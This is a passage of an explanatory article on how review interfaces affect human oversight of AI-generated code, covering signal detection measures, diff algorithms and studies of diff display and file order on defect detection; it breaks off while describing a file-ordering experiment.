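# How review tools and interface friction affect human oversight of AI output

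## What does a human reviewer do, and how can the quality of a review be measured?

Human oversight of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and can correct or stop it. The output may be a change to a program, an answer to a research question, or the next step of an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. People check this output through an interface, such as a web page that shows the old and new versions of a file side by side, a chat window with links to sources, or a small box with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons. The interface's designers choose what the person sees first, how many clicks it takes to reach the evidence, and how much work it takes to refuse. How much these choices affect whether people catch mistakes is a question for software engineering, AI safety,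 and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

Code review is a good place to begin because programmers were checking one another's code long before AI wrote any of it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) reviews 139 papers from 2019 or earlier.

### A review of one small change

In code review, developers other than the author read a change before it joins the main code. The author submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes with a description. The reviewers read it mainly as a diff, a display of the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Suppose that an AI coding agent has opened a pull request for an online shop, with the description "Free shipping should start at exactly 50 euros, not just above it". The diff marks the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign:

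```
- if order.total > 50:
+ if order.subtotal >= 50:
      shipping = 0
```

The reviewer reads the two lines and works out what they are for. The change from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" matches the description. The reviewer then looks for flaws, and may miss that `total` has become `subtotal`. Another file defines the subtotal as the price before vouchers. A customer who buys goods for 60 euros with a 20-euro voucher pays only 40 euros but now gets free shipping, which the shop never intended. The automatic tests all pass because none of them includes an order with a voucher. This is a silent defect, a flaw that triggers no failed test or other visible warning.

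At the end, the reviewer comments and gives a verdict. Davila and Nunes list three verdicts: accept, reject, or rework, which starts another round once the author has revised the code. *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, 2025) describes how reviewers reach a verdict. They typically build up context before inspecting the code, and they compare what the author wrote with the solution they expected and the one they would consider ideal. In the shop example, the expected solution adds a single character to the old line, and the changed word looks odd only to a reviewer who has formed that expectation.

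Checking an agent's work involves the same steps. If an agent reports that a tenant must give three months' notice, the person reads the answer, recalls what the question was for, compares the answer with the lease, and then uses, queries or discards it. If an agent that is clearing disk space wants to delete a folder, the person may see an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse the agent's next action. To answer it well, the person has to work out why the agent chose that folder and whether anyone still needs the contents. Some of the evidence will be in the trace, the record of the agent's steps, reasoning and screenshots. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight in general as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Its example is a radiologist who spots a wrong reading by an AI tool, judges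 it a danger to the patient, and changes the report. The stakes of the last step differ, because a team can usually reverse a bad code change but may not be able to recover a deleted folder.

Much more of this work now reaches human reviewers than a few years ago. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported in November on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. In the results, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the finding about review capacity.

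Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among respondents who had worked at any company before AI tools arrived, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, but they also reported a result that doesn't favor such tools. Developers who used AI to help them review had no less trouble keeping up.

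### Three kinds of friction

Interface friction is the time, effort or steps that an interface adds to an action, by accident or on purpose. Reviewers encounter it when they look for evidence, move around the material, or give a verdict.

In the shop example, the missing evidence is the definition of `subtotal`. In other reviews, it is often the reason for the change. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) summarises Bacchelli and Bird's interviews with Microsoft developers, which found that reviewers need the rationale more than any other information and rely mainly on the description to learn it. AI tools have made descriptions fuller but have not made the reasons easier to find out. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said that descriptions now lacked needed context less often than before, while 20% said more often. Yet 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain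 or justify a change, while 26% said less often. A fluent description is now weaker evidence that somebody thought the change through.

Navigating the material is a separate effort, because a reviewer can have everything available and still lose track of it. In *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, Baum and Schneider drew on interviews with 24 software professionals from 19 companies. Many of them tried to find a reading order that helped them understand a change, but fell back on whatever order the tool offered. One complained that "you sometimes get lost". For large changes, they wanted the search and links of a programming environment, where clicking on `subtotal` opens its definition. A person scrolling through a long trace of an agent's work has much the same need.

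Refusing is often more work than approving. Approval may take one click, while a rejection requires a written reason and a second review of the same change. Someone who refuses an agent's action may also have to work out what the agent should do instead. Gaube and colleagues include effort, delay and cost among the conditions that determine whether an intervention is feasible. Designers also deliberately add friction to the decision. Cognitive forcing, for instance, makes people think before they accept advice, perhaps by asking for their own answer first.

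### Catching more flaws and being more suspicious

The obvious measure of a review is the detection rate, the share of flawed items that the reviewer identifies as flawed. Accepting a wrong AI output is a case of overreliance. One common cause is automation complacency, checking an automated system too little because it is usually right.

A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate alone is not enough to measure the quality of a review. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. They remark that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", so they place true but surprising statements beside the errors and also score whether the candidate leaves those statements alone. The corresponding measure for a review is the false alarm rate, the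 share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly marks as flawed.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for studying how people detect errors in AI output. The theory treats each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items give more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some sound code looks odd and some bad code looks fine. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence passes a personal threshold. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the reviewer. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, they are:

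d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who guesses, and it grows as the reviewer gets better at telling flawed items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag items and negative for one who flags them readily.

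Take 200 code changes, of which 20 are flawed and 180 sound, and let comparable reviewers check them with two interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes flagged | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound changes flagged | 18 of 180 | 54 of 180 |
| Detection rate (H) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53 | 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37 |
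| Criterion (c) | ≈ 0.51 | ≈ −0.16 |

B's reviewers miss only four flaws, compared with eight for A's, because they are more suspicious and flag more changes of every kind. They are no better than A's at telling flawed changes from good ones, so the detection rate alone makes B look better than it is. The slightly lower d' under B should not count against it, because with only 20 flawed changes each d' has a standard error of about 0.3. The shift in c is large enough that chance is a less likely explanation. The model predicts that if A's reviewers lowered their threshold until they also caught 16 flaws, they would raise about 44 false alarms, compared with B's 54.

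B may still be the right choice. Compared with A, its reviewers catch four more flaws at the price of 36 more false alarms, so the exchange pays if a missed flaw does more than nine times the harm of a needless objection. For software that controls an insulin pump it probably does, and for the colour of a button it does not. Peh and colleagues give the general rule for the best threshold. A reviewer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one, where

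β = (share sound / share flawed) × (stakes on a sound item / stakes on a flawed item)

and the stakes are the value of the right verdict plus the cost of the wrong one. With nine sound changes to every flawed one and equal stakes, β is 9, and the reviewer should object only on strong evidence. If the stakes on a flawed change are nine times higher, β falls to 1, which corresponds to a c of zero.

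When a sample is small, a reviewer may find every flaw, such as five out of five. The detection rate is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. Perception researchers correct for this by adding half a count where a rate reaches its limit, as in *Mistaking imagination for reality*. Peh and colleagues apply a similar correction to every rate, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6.

Research on misinformation has found the pattern of interface B in real people. Bad News is a browser game that teaches players the tricks of fake news by letting them use those tricks. In early evaluations, players trusted false headlines less after playing, which the designers took as a sign that the game worked. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report that two of them re-analysed the data with methods from signal detection theory. In all but two cases, players had become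 more suspicious of headlines in general, including true ones, and no better at telling true from false. One exception depended on true headlines so famous that players already rated them near the top of the scale. The other came from an Indian study in which every player saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that study with 150 Indian participants, swapping the sets for half of them, and found no measurable change in suspicion or in the ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

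An interface that makes evidence easier to reach should raise d', because the reviewer has more to go on. Making rejection harder should mainly shift c. A reviewer who must write a paragraph to reject a change will approve some doubtful ones that they would have rejected with a single click, even though they understand the code equally well. In practice, harder rejection can also lower d', because a reviewer who expects to approve anyway has little reason to look for evidence.

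### Comments, minutes and approvals

Software teams seldom know H or F for their own reviewers. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, the flaws that reach users, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics. Escaped defects are an imperfect measure because their number also depends on how many flaws the code had to begin with and how many of them anyone noticed later, and it leaves out false alarms. Researchers often avoid measuring reviewers too. Davila and Nunes found that most evaluations of tools for supporting code review involved no human subjects. Both teams and researchers can instead use the comments, times and verdicts that the review tool already records.

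Comments are easy to count, but a mistaken comment counts as much as a correct one, and ten remarks about variable names do not make up for a missed voucher bug. A file that receives fewer comments also does not necessarily have more bugs later. The count has recently become a weaker sign of human attention, too. When Newman and colleagues asked developers how they used AI in review, 23% said they had it generate comments and post them automatically, without editing.

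Neither a long nor a short review time shows how good a review was. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on the shop's pull request may have traced `subtotal` through three files, or may have been delayed by a slow search function and a phone call. An interface that puts the definition next to the diff could make the review both shorter and better. Speed is also a poor target. Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take but don't score it, because a candidate who submits the AI's answer without reading it will always be the fastest.

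Approval rates depend on how much of the work is sound and on how willing people are to object. A's reviewers approved 170 of the 200 changes, or 85%. Someone who rejected 30 changes at random would have the same approval rate but would catch about three flaws instead of twelve. Social pressure also affects the rate. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors are in a hurry and "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

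To calculate detection and false alarm rates, experimenters need to know which items are flawed, so they plant flaws themselves, called seeded defects. Seeding has pitfalls, which are a matter of test design. Experimenters also have to decide beforehand what counts as a flaw. Langer and colleagues point out that this is fairly straightforward for inaccurate outputs, but that studying the detection of unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Scoring needs the same care, even for something as plain as the shop's pull request, because a reviewer who rejects it for the clumsy name `subtotal` has flagged a flawed change without finding the flaw.

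## Does the way a diff is displayed change how many defects reviewers find?

In the shop's pull request, the diff put the old line directly above the new one, so the changed word was at least easy to compare. But diffs often put the two versions of a line far apart, for example when a programmer or an agent moves a function to tidy a file and also edits the function.

### How a standard diff works

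Suppose that a file in the shop's code has six lines, labelled here with letters:

```
A  def free_shipping(order):
B      limit = 50
C      return order.total >= limit
D  def gift_wrap(order):
E      price = 4
F      return price * order.items
```

An agent moves `free_shipping` below `gift_wrap` and changes `>=` to `>` in line C. The new file reads D, E, F, A, B, C′, where C′ is `return order.total > limit`. A customer who spends exactly 50 euros now has to pay for shipping.

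A standard diff program compares whole lines, which either match or don't, so a line C and its edited version C′ count as unrelated. The program finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of lines that occur in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It keeps those lines and marks the rest of the old file as deleted and the rest of the new file as added. *Spotting the Difference* (Lanna, 2009), a thesis on tools for comparing code, describes the longest common subsequence as the usual basis of such tools.

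Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. It is 0 if i or j is 0. Otherwise:

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if old line i matches new line j

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1), if it doesn't

Applying the rule row by row, with the old file down the side and the new one across the top, gives this table:

| | D | E | F | A | B | C′ |
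|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The answer is the 3 in the bottom right corner, which stands for D, E and F. The moved function offers only A and B. The program therefore keeps `gift_wrap` and reports the other function as three deletions and three additions:

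```
- def free_shipping(order):
-     limit = 50
-     return order.total >= limit
  def gift_wrap(order):
      price = 4
      return price * order.items
+ def free_shipping(order):
+     limit = 50
+     return order.total > limit
```

For two files of 10,000 lines, the full table would have 100 million cells. The Myers algorithm, the default in the version control system Git, avoids filling in most of them. It treats the table as a grid to cross from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step down deletes an old line, a step right adds a new one, and a diagonal step, possible only where two lines match, doesn't count as an edit. The algorithm finds how far it can get with no edits, then one, then two, and stores only the farthest point on each diagonal. It stops when it reaches the bottom right corner, so it is fast when the files are similar. In the example, it needs six edits.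 Keeping A and B instead of D, E and F would take eight.

Git's three other algorithms also show changes as deleted and added lines (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *BDiff*), and none of them marks the missing equals sign. The sign is missing from the last of three lines that all look new, and a reviewer will notice this only by comparing that line with a deleted one, which in a real pull request may be in another file. Most reviewers work with diffs of this type. GitHub, the review tool Gerrit and Meta's in-house tool all apply the Myers algorithm to lines (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024, *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool*). Gullstrand Heander (2025) observes in *Towards Modeling and Improving Human Centered Code Review* that review tools have changed little since the first ones appeared, while programming environments have improved a great deal.

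### What other displays would show

GitHub lets reviewers choose between a unified view, which is a single column like the one above, and a split view, with the old file on the left and the new one on the right. Both show the same deletions and additions. In the split view, the deleted function and the added one further down would each be opposite an empty space, so the two versions of line C would still not be side by side.

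Many tools also highlight the changed characters within a line. To do so, they pair a deleted line with an added one, which they usually look for in the same run of changed lines. This works for `total` and `subtotal` in the shop's pull request but fails for the moved function, because `gift_wrap` lies between the deleted lines and the added ones.

Syntax-aware tools compare the structure of the code instead of its lines. A parser first turns each version into a syntax tree, in which a function contains statements and a statement contains names and operators. GumTree, a widely used tool, then matches identical branches from the top down and the larger parts around them from the bottom up. It outputs a list of parts to add, delete, update or move. For the shop's file, the ideal output would be one moved function and one changed operator. *srcDiff* (Decker, Al-Ramadan and colleagues, 2026)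 gives a real example in which a programmer put an existing line inside a new `if` statement and replaced `m_widget` with `m_options` in that line. The line-based diff shows one deleted line and three added ones. The paper's tool marks only the new `if` statement and the replaced name.

Diff tools that compare syntax trees also make errors. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite an experiment in which three such tools matched parts of the code wrongly in 20% to 36% of file revisions, depending on the tool. They show how this happens when a programmer replaces two copies of the same code with one shared function. GumTree can match each part of the code with only one other part, so it matches one copy with the shared function and the other with unrelated new code. A reviewer who trusts that display will misread the change. Decker and colleagues note that most syntax-aware tools also ignore comments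 and spacing, which programmers read and edit all the time.

The tool by Lu and colleagues finds moved code without a parser. It starts from Git's diff, lists every plausible pairing of lines and blocks between the two versions, and selects the best combination. It can mark a block as moved and also mark an edit inside it, which is what the shop's reviewer needs.

Refactoring-aware tools detect refactorings, which change the structure of code but should leave its behaviour the same, such as moving or renaming a function. Brito and Valente (2021), in *RAID*, added a button to GitHub's diff beside each detected refactoring. Clicking it opens a window with the old and new versions side by side and the edited lines highlighted. *RefactorInsight* (2021) describes a design that instead folds refactorings behind a short description so that reviewers can concentrate on changes in behaviour. Folding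 saves more reading, but it is riskier. Brito and Valente note that programmers usually make small edits to code they refactor. If a tool folded `free_shipping` behind the label "moved", without mentioning the edit, the defect would be harder to find than in the plain diff.

Another option is to regroup the edits. *D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) presents an editor that shows three successive versions of a file, so that a developer can shift edits from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. The shop's agent could put the move in one commit and the altered line in another. Even a line-based diff of the second commit would then show C directly above C′. Whether splitting changes this way improves reviews is a separate question from how a tool displays them.

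### What the experiments measured

*An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* (2023) comes closest to testing whether a display affects bug finding. Its 12 participants searched two commits for bugs, and each used both of GitHub's views. They showed less visual strain with the unified view, and the researchers suggest that lower effort can lead to a more thorough analysis and so more bugs found. However, they found no statistically significant differences between the views in any variable they examined.

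With 12 participants, a study can miss a large effect. Suppose that each person looks for one bug in each view. Eleven find it with the unified view, only six of those 11 also find it with the split view, and the twelfth person finds it with neither. The detection rates differ by 42 percentage points, with five people doing better with the unified view and none doing worse. Yet an exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. A null result from 12 people is therefore evidence only against an effect so strong that at least half of them do better with one view and almost nobody does worse. It does not show that the views are equally good.

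Lanna's experiment offers better evidence that a display can make people miss differences. Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, compared six pairs of Java files, three in the two-pane display of Eclipse, a programming environment, and three in a one-pane display that Lanna designed. Eight people read each pair in each display. Lanna's display merged both versions into a single text, highlighted individual words and symbols, and coloured additions, deletions and modifications differently. Participants described 14% of the differences wrongly, incompletely or not at all with Lanna's display, compared with 20% with Eclipse. They also worked about 60% faster on average with Lanna's display, after Lanna excluded one very slow person.

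The results differed most clearly for a change that lay beyond the right edge of the Eclipse pane. Only two of eight people spotted it in Eclipse, while all eight spotted it in the new display. Some participants did not scroll sideways even when a line visibly ran off the screen. Participants scored worst on reordered lines and had trouble with them in both displays, so the new one might not have helped much with the shop's moved function.

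The overall improvement in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. The number of wrong answers differed significantly for only one of the six pairs of files. Lanna combined the six results into a p-value of 0.043, but the method assumes independent tests, and the same people took part in all six. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the single pane from that of the finer highlighting.

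Lanna asked people to report differences, not to judge whether they were defects. If a shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, a reviewer who sees that `>=` has become `>` still has to know about that promise to recognize the defect. A better diff can help only with defects that come from changing existing code, because in entirely new code every line is an addition and no diff can single out the faulty character.

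Other tests with people say even less about defects:

| Test | Displays | People | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking study | GitHub's split and unified views | 12 | Visual strain and eye movements during a search for bugs |
| Lanna | One pane with fine highlighting, and Eclipse's two panes | 16 | Differences reported, time and preference |
| Decker and colleagues | srcDiff, GumTree, GitHub and Mergely | 69 | Ratings of accuracy, clarity and readability, and preference |
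| Lu and colleagues | BDiff and other diff tools | 10 | Ratings of the quality of the diffs |
| Brito and Valente | GitHub's diff with refactoring buttons, without a control group | 8 | Lines to review, clicks and opinions |
| Muto and colleagues | A three-version editor and a standard editor | 8 | Time and accuracy in regrouping edits, and opinions |

The largest of these is an experiment that Decker and colleagues summarise from their earlier work. Participants compared four displays of 14 real changes and generally rated srcDiff the most readable and understandable. "Accuracy" here meant how well a display seemed to represent the change, not what share of defects participants found. People may prefer a display that makes them feel they understand a change even if it doesn't help them find more defects.

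Brito and Valente observed professionals using their tool at work for three months but did not count defects. The tool reduced the median number of lines needed to show a moved function or other moved code from 14.5 to 2. Brito and Valente infer from this that reviewing takes less effort. Reviewers often ignored the extra help, clicking on 29% of the buttons for moved functions and 13% of those for functions with changed signatures, meaning their names, inputs or outputs. In a study by Muto and colleagues, participants arranged changes but did not review them. Their median time to regroup edits fell from 530 to 230 seconds, with no significant difference in accuracy.

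Developers of diff tools often evaluate them without reviewers. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis tested whether their tool matched the right pieces of code in 988 commits, and *RefactorInsight* took a median of less than 0.2 seconds to process each commit in its evaluation. *Towards refactoring-aware code review* (2014) proposed a tool to reduce the time developers need to review code accurately, a goal more closely related to finding defects. None of the tests of syntax-aware or refactoring-aware diffs described here measured how many defects reviewers found.

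### Do reviewers and code matter more than the display?

Older research on code inspection, a more formal type of review, gives a reason to expect little effect from changing how reviews are done. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) randomly varied the structure of 88 inspections over 18 months on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone switching software. Each inspection used one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. None of these choices significantly affected the number of defects found, although the researchers stopped using a single reviewer alone partway through because those inspections found the fewest. Fixing defects between sessions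 made inspections take much longer.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, fitted a statistical model to the same inspections to explain the large variation that remained. In their model, code size accounts for about 16% of the variation in defects found, the part of the compiler the code belonged to for 12%, and the presence of two particular reviewers for 18%. Team size, number of sessions and repairs together account for about 2%, and the rest is unexplained. The model does not include the code's authors separately because most of them worked on particular parts of the compiler, so differences between parts may be differences between authors.

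These figures concern the number of defects found, not the share found. A longer file usually has more defects, so its reviewers can report more without being more skilled. The 28% that size and function explain may therefore reflect how many defects the code had. The 18% for the two reviewers is better evidence of a difference in skill, because the researchers assigned reviewers at random.

The finding does not carry over directly to displays. Porter and colleagues did not vary how the code looked, so display could not explain any of the variation in their results, however important it is. Their reviewers also read whole units of new code, averaging about 300 lines, rather than diffs. The researchers conclude that future work should improve the techniques reviewers use, which they say include computer support, rather than the structure of inspections. If anything, this is a reason to study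 displays.

The warning about noise still applies. If reviewers and code differ this much, comparing a few people who use one display with a few who use another may mostly measure differences between the people in each group. Lanna reduced this problem by having every participant use both displays and showing every pair of files in both.

Changing the display can be worthwhile even when display differences explain only a small share of the variation in defect detection. Suppose reviewers find 60% of defects with one display and 70% with another, and each display is used for half of the defects. The display then explains only about 1% of the variation in whether a reviewer finds a given defect (0.05² divided by 0.65 × 0.35). But switching from the worse display to the better one would reduce the share of defects missed from 40% to 30%, and a team can switch without replacing any reviewers.

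## Do the order and size of a change affect which defects are found?

A clear diff helps only if the reviewer reads it carefully. Most pull requests change several files, and GitHub and Gerrit list them alphabetically by path. If the shop's agent changes `cart.py`, `checkout.py` and `vouchers.py`, reviewers see the cart code first and the voucher code last simply because of the file names. The more files there are, the longer a reviewer has to concentrate before reaching the last one.

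### The first file and the last

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) begins with an analysis of 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Among pull requests with two to ten files, files nearer the top of the list had more review comments. The rank correlation between position and number of comments was −0.20, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The researchers also fitted a model that accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting, and whether a file contained tests, which often come late in the alphabet and attract few comments. Its coefficients imply that the last of five files has about 24% lower odds of getting any comment than a similar file in first place.

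The number of comments is a poor measure of defects found, and a file's name may be related to what it contains. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the file order. The 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a change containing five short Java files, two of which had a seeded defect. In one file, according to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other file multiplied the shipping cost by a factor that depended on the country. It lacked a `break` statement after the case for the United Kingdom, so the program also ran the next case, which doubled the cost.

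For 56 participants, the discount file came first and the shipping file last. For the other 50, the researchers renamed the files to reverse their positions. The participants didn't know about the seeded defects. The researchers counted a defect as found only if a participant's remark clearly described it.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
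| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The paper's headline figure is that participants had 64% lower odds of finding the discount defect when its file came last instead of first. The odds, meaning the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, were 34/22 (1.55) when the file came first and 18/32 (0.56) when it came last. The probability of finding the defect fell less steeply, from 61% to 36%, which is a drop of 25 percentage points or about 41%.

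In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) mistake odds for probabilities when they write that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected than bugs in the last. The table gives 69% for the discount defect and 43% for the two defects together. They also misquote a result about one defect as a result about bugs in general.

For the shipping defect, the 9-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that position didn't matter. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points in favour of the last position to 28 points in favour of the first, which includes an effect as large as the one for the discount defect. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that a missing `break` is easier to find because reviewers can recognise the pattern without understanding the code, while the discount defect requires them to compare the code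 with its documentation. One participant reported always looking for `break` statements after missing them before. The explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p is about 0.25).

The researchers propose two causes for the effect of position: attention decrement, which is the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a series, and the limited capacity of working memory, which briefly holds the information a person is using. Reviewers who are still keeping the early files in mind may have less capacity for the later ones. The experiment measured neither cause directly, but it did record which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. This difference is consistent with a decline in attention, but the first file is also on the screen while reviewers are getting oriented. Because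 the results include no false alarm rates, they can't show whether reviewers noticed less in the last file or had become less willing to report a doubt.

Afterwards, about three quarters of participants said that position had not affected whether they found the defects. Fregnan and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are unaware of the bias, but most of these participants may have been right about themselves. A difference of 25 percentage points can arise if position changes the outcome for only one person in four.

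### Do later files have more bugs afterwards?

If reviewers pay less attention to files further down the list, they should miss more bugs in those files. Rahman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 projects. They labelled a file as having had a latent bug, meaning one the review had missed, if the next pull request that changed the file included a commit to it with a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in the message. The share of files with this label rose from 56.7% for the first file in the list to 61.5% for the 30th.

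These rates look alarmingly high because they cover only the 756,814 cases in which a later pull request changed the file again, which leaves out files that worked well and were never changed again. The label is also broad, since a later fix may repair a much older defect or adapt the file to a requirement that didn't exist at the time of the review. Two evaluators checked a sample of 384 commit messages and agreed with the labels in 97% and 99% of cases. This shows that the keywords identify bug fixes fairly well, but not that the previous reviewer could have seen the bug.

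Such a loose measure can hide a real effect. If 20% of the files really had a missed bug, and the method labelled 90% of those files and 50% of the others, it would label 58% of all files, close to the reported 57.5%. The measured difference between positions would then be only 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5) times the real one, so the observed rise of 4.8 points would correspond to a rise of 12 points in missed bugs. The low correlation between position and the label (0.022) therefore doesn't prove that position hardly matters.

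The measure can also create an effect where there is none if labelling errors differ by position, which they probably do. Only very large pull requests have a file at position 30, so comparing that position with position 1 partly means comparing huge changes with ordinary ones. Alphabetical order also puts certain kinds of file early and others late. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for a file's complexity or for how often developers change it, both of which predict bugs. A fairer comparison would use the first and last files of pull requests of the same size, preferably with the files in random order. As it stands, the rise is compatible with the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues but adds little to it.

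The discussion in *Does Order Matter?* seems to contradict its results. It describes the early files, which get more comments, as "disproportionately associated with latent bugs", and gives a figure of over 57%. But in the results, position 1 has the lowest rate, and 57% is roughly the average across all positions. The results are more trustworthy because they include the rate for each position.

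Rahman and colleagues also report what they call an attention-effectiveness gap. Among pull requests of the same size, files that later got the bug label had 17% higher odds of having received a review comment. Comments may still prevent bugs, because reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which also tend to have more bugs, and those files might have needed even more fixes without the comments. The gap also can't be attributed to file order, because the statistical models behind it don't include position. The finding supports only the narrower warning that a team can't treat a file as safe because reviewers have discussed it.

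The number of files had a stronger relation to comments. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. At that rate, the odds are about half as high with ten files as with two. Some of this drop may occur simply because reviewers write a similar number of comments, perhaps two or three, on every pull request, so a smaller share of the files receives comments when there are more of them.

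### Other ways to order the files

In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, only 10% considered alphabetical file order optimal, and 66% wanted files grouped by their dependencies or an order they could set themselves. The survey also found that 64% were worried or unsure whether the default order made them miss bugs, but this doesn't show how many suspected a problem, because it combines them with those who were unsure. The summary gives the same figure, 57.6%, for the share who said alphabetical order makes them switch context more and the share who use a different order, so one of the two may be an error.

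Many reviewers already depart from the alphabetical file list. *Not One to Rule Them All* analyses the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests, and in 44.6% of them the reviewer jumped back up the list at least once. Of these out-of-order reviews, about 21% went strictly from the largest diff to the smallest, and 18% started with the files most similar to the pull request's description. Where a change included both tests and other code, 29% took the tests first. These shares are hard to interpret because the researchers did not work out how many matches would occur by chance. For example, when a reviewer comments on only two files, in reverse alphabetical order, the larger diff will come first about half the time by chance.

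Out-of-order reviewers also commented on a slightly larger share of the files, 42% compared with 39%. Thorough reviewers may be more likely to leave the default order, rather than leaving it making them more thorough, because someone who comments on many files has more opportunities to go back up the list.

In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) studied reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming environment made by their employer, JetBrains. They collected 51,566 reviews and analysed the 9,475 that were suitable for comparing orders. Files shown later again tended to receive fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.12. They then calculated where the commented files would have appeared if the tool had listed the largest diffs first. One of their measures averages 1 divided by the position of the first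 commented file over all reviews, so an order that always puts a commented file first scores 1. Random order scored 0.49, alphabetical order 0.54, and largest-diff-first 0.56.

The largest-diff order has a small advantage, but the comparison is biased against it. Reviewers commented while looking at an alphabetical list, so if position attracts comments, the alphabetical order gets credit for comments it caused. The comparison is also biased in favor of the largest-diff order, because a file with more changed lines gives reviewers more to remark on, whether or not it has more defects. Bagirov and colleagues treat every commented file as problematic, so their results can't show which order would help reviewers find defects.

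Trials with reviewers are rarer. *Not One to Rule Them All* cites one by Olewicki and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which files would need comments or revisions and put those files first. With this order, their 29 reviewers wrote 23% more comments than with the standard order and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested an order designed to help reviewers understand a change. Their theory is that a tool should keep related pieces of a change together and show information before the reviewer needs it. In the shop's case, the definition of `subtotal` would come just before the line that uses it, even if their files are far apart in alphabetical order. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small change and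 two large ones to a text editor. For each large change, the researchers prepared the best and worst possible orders according to the theory.

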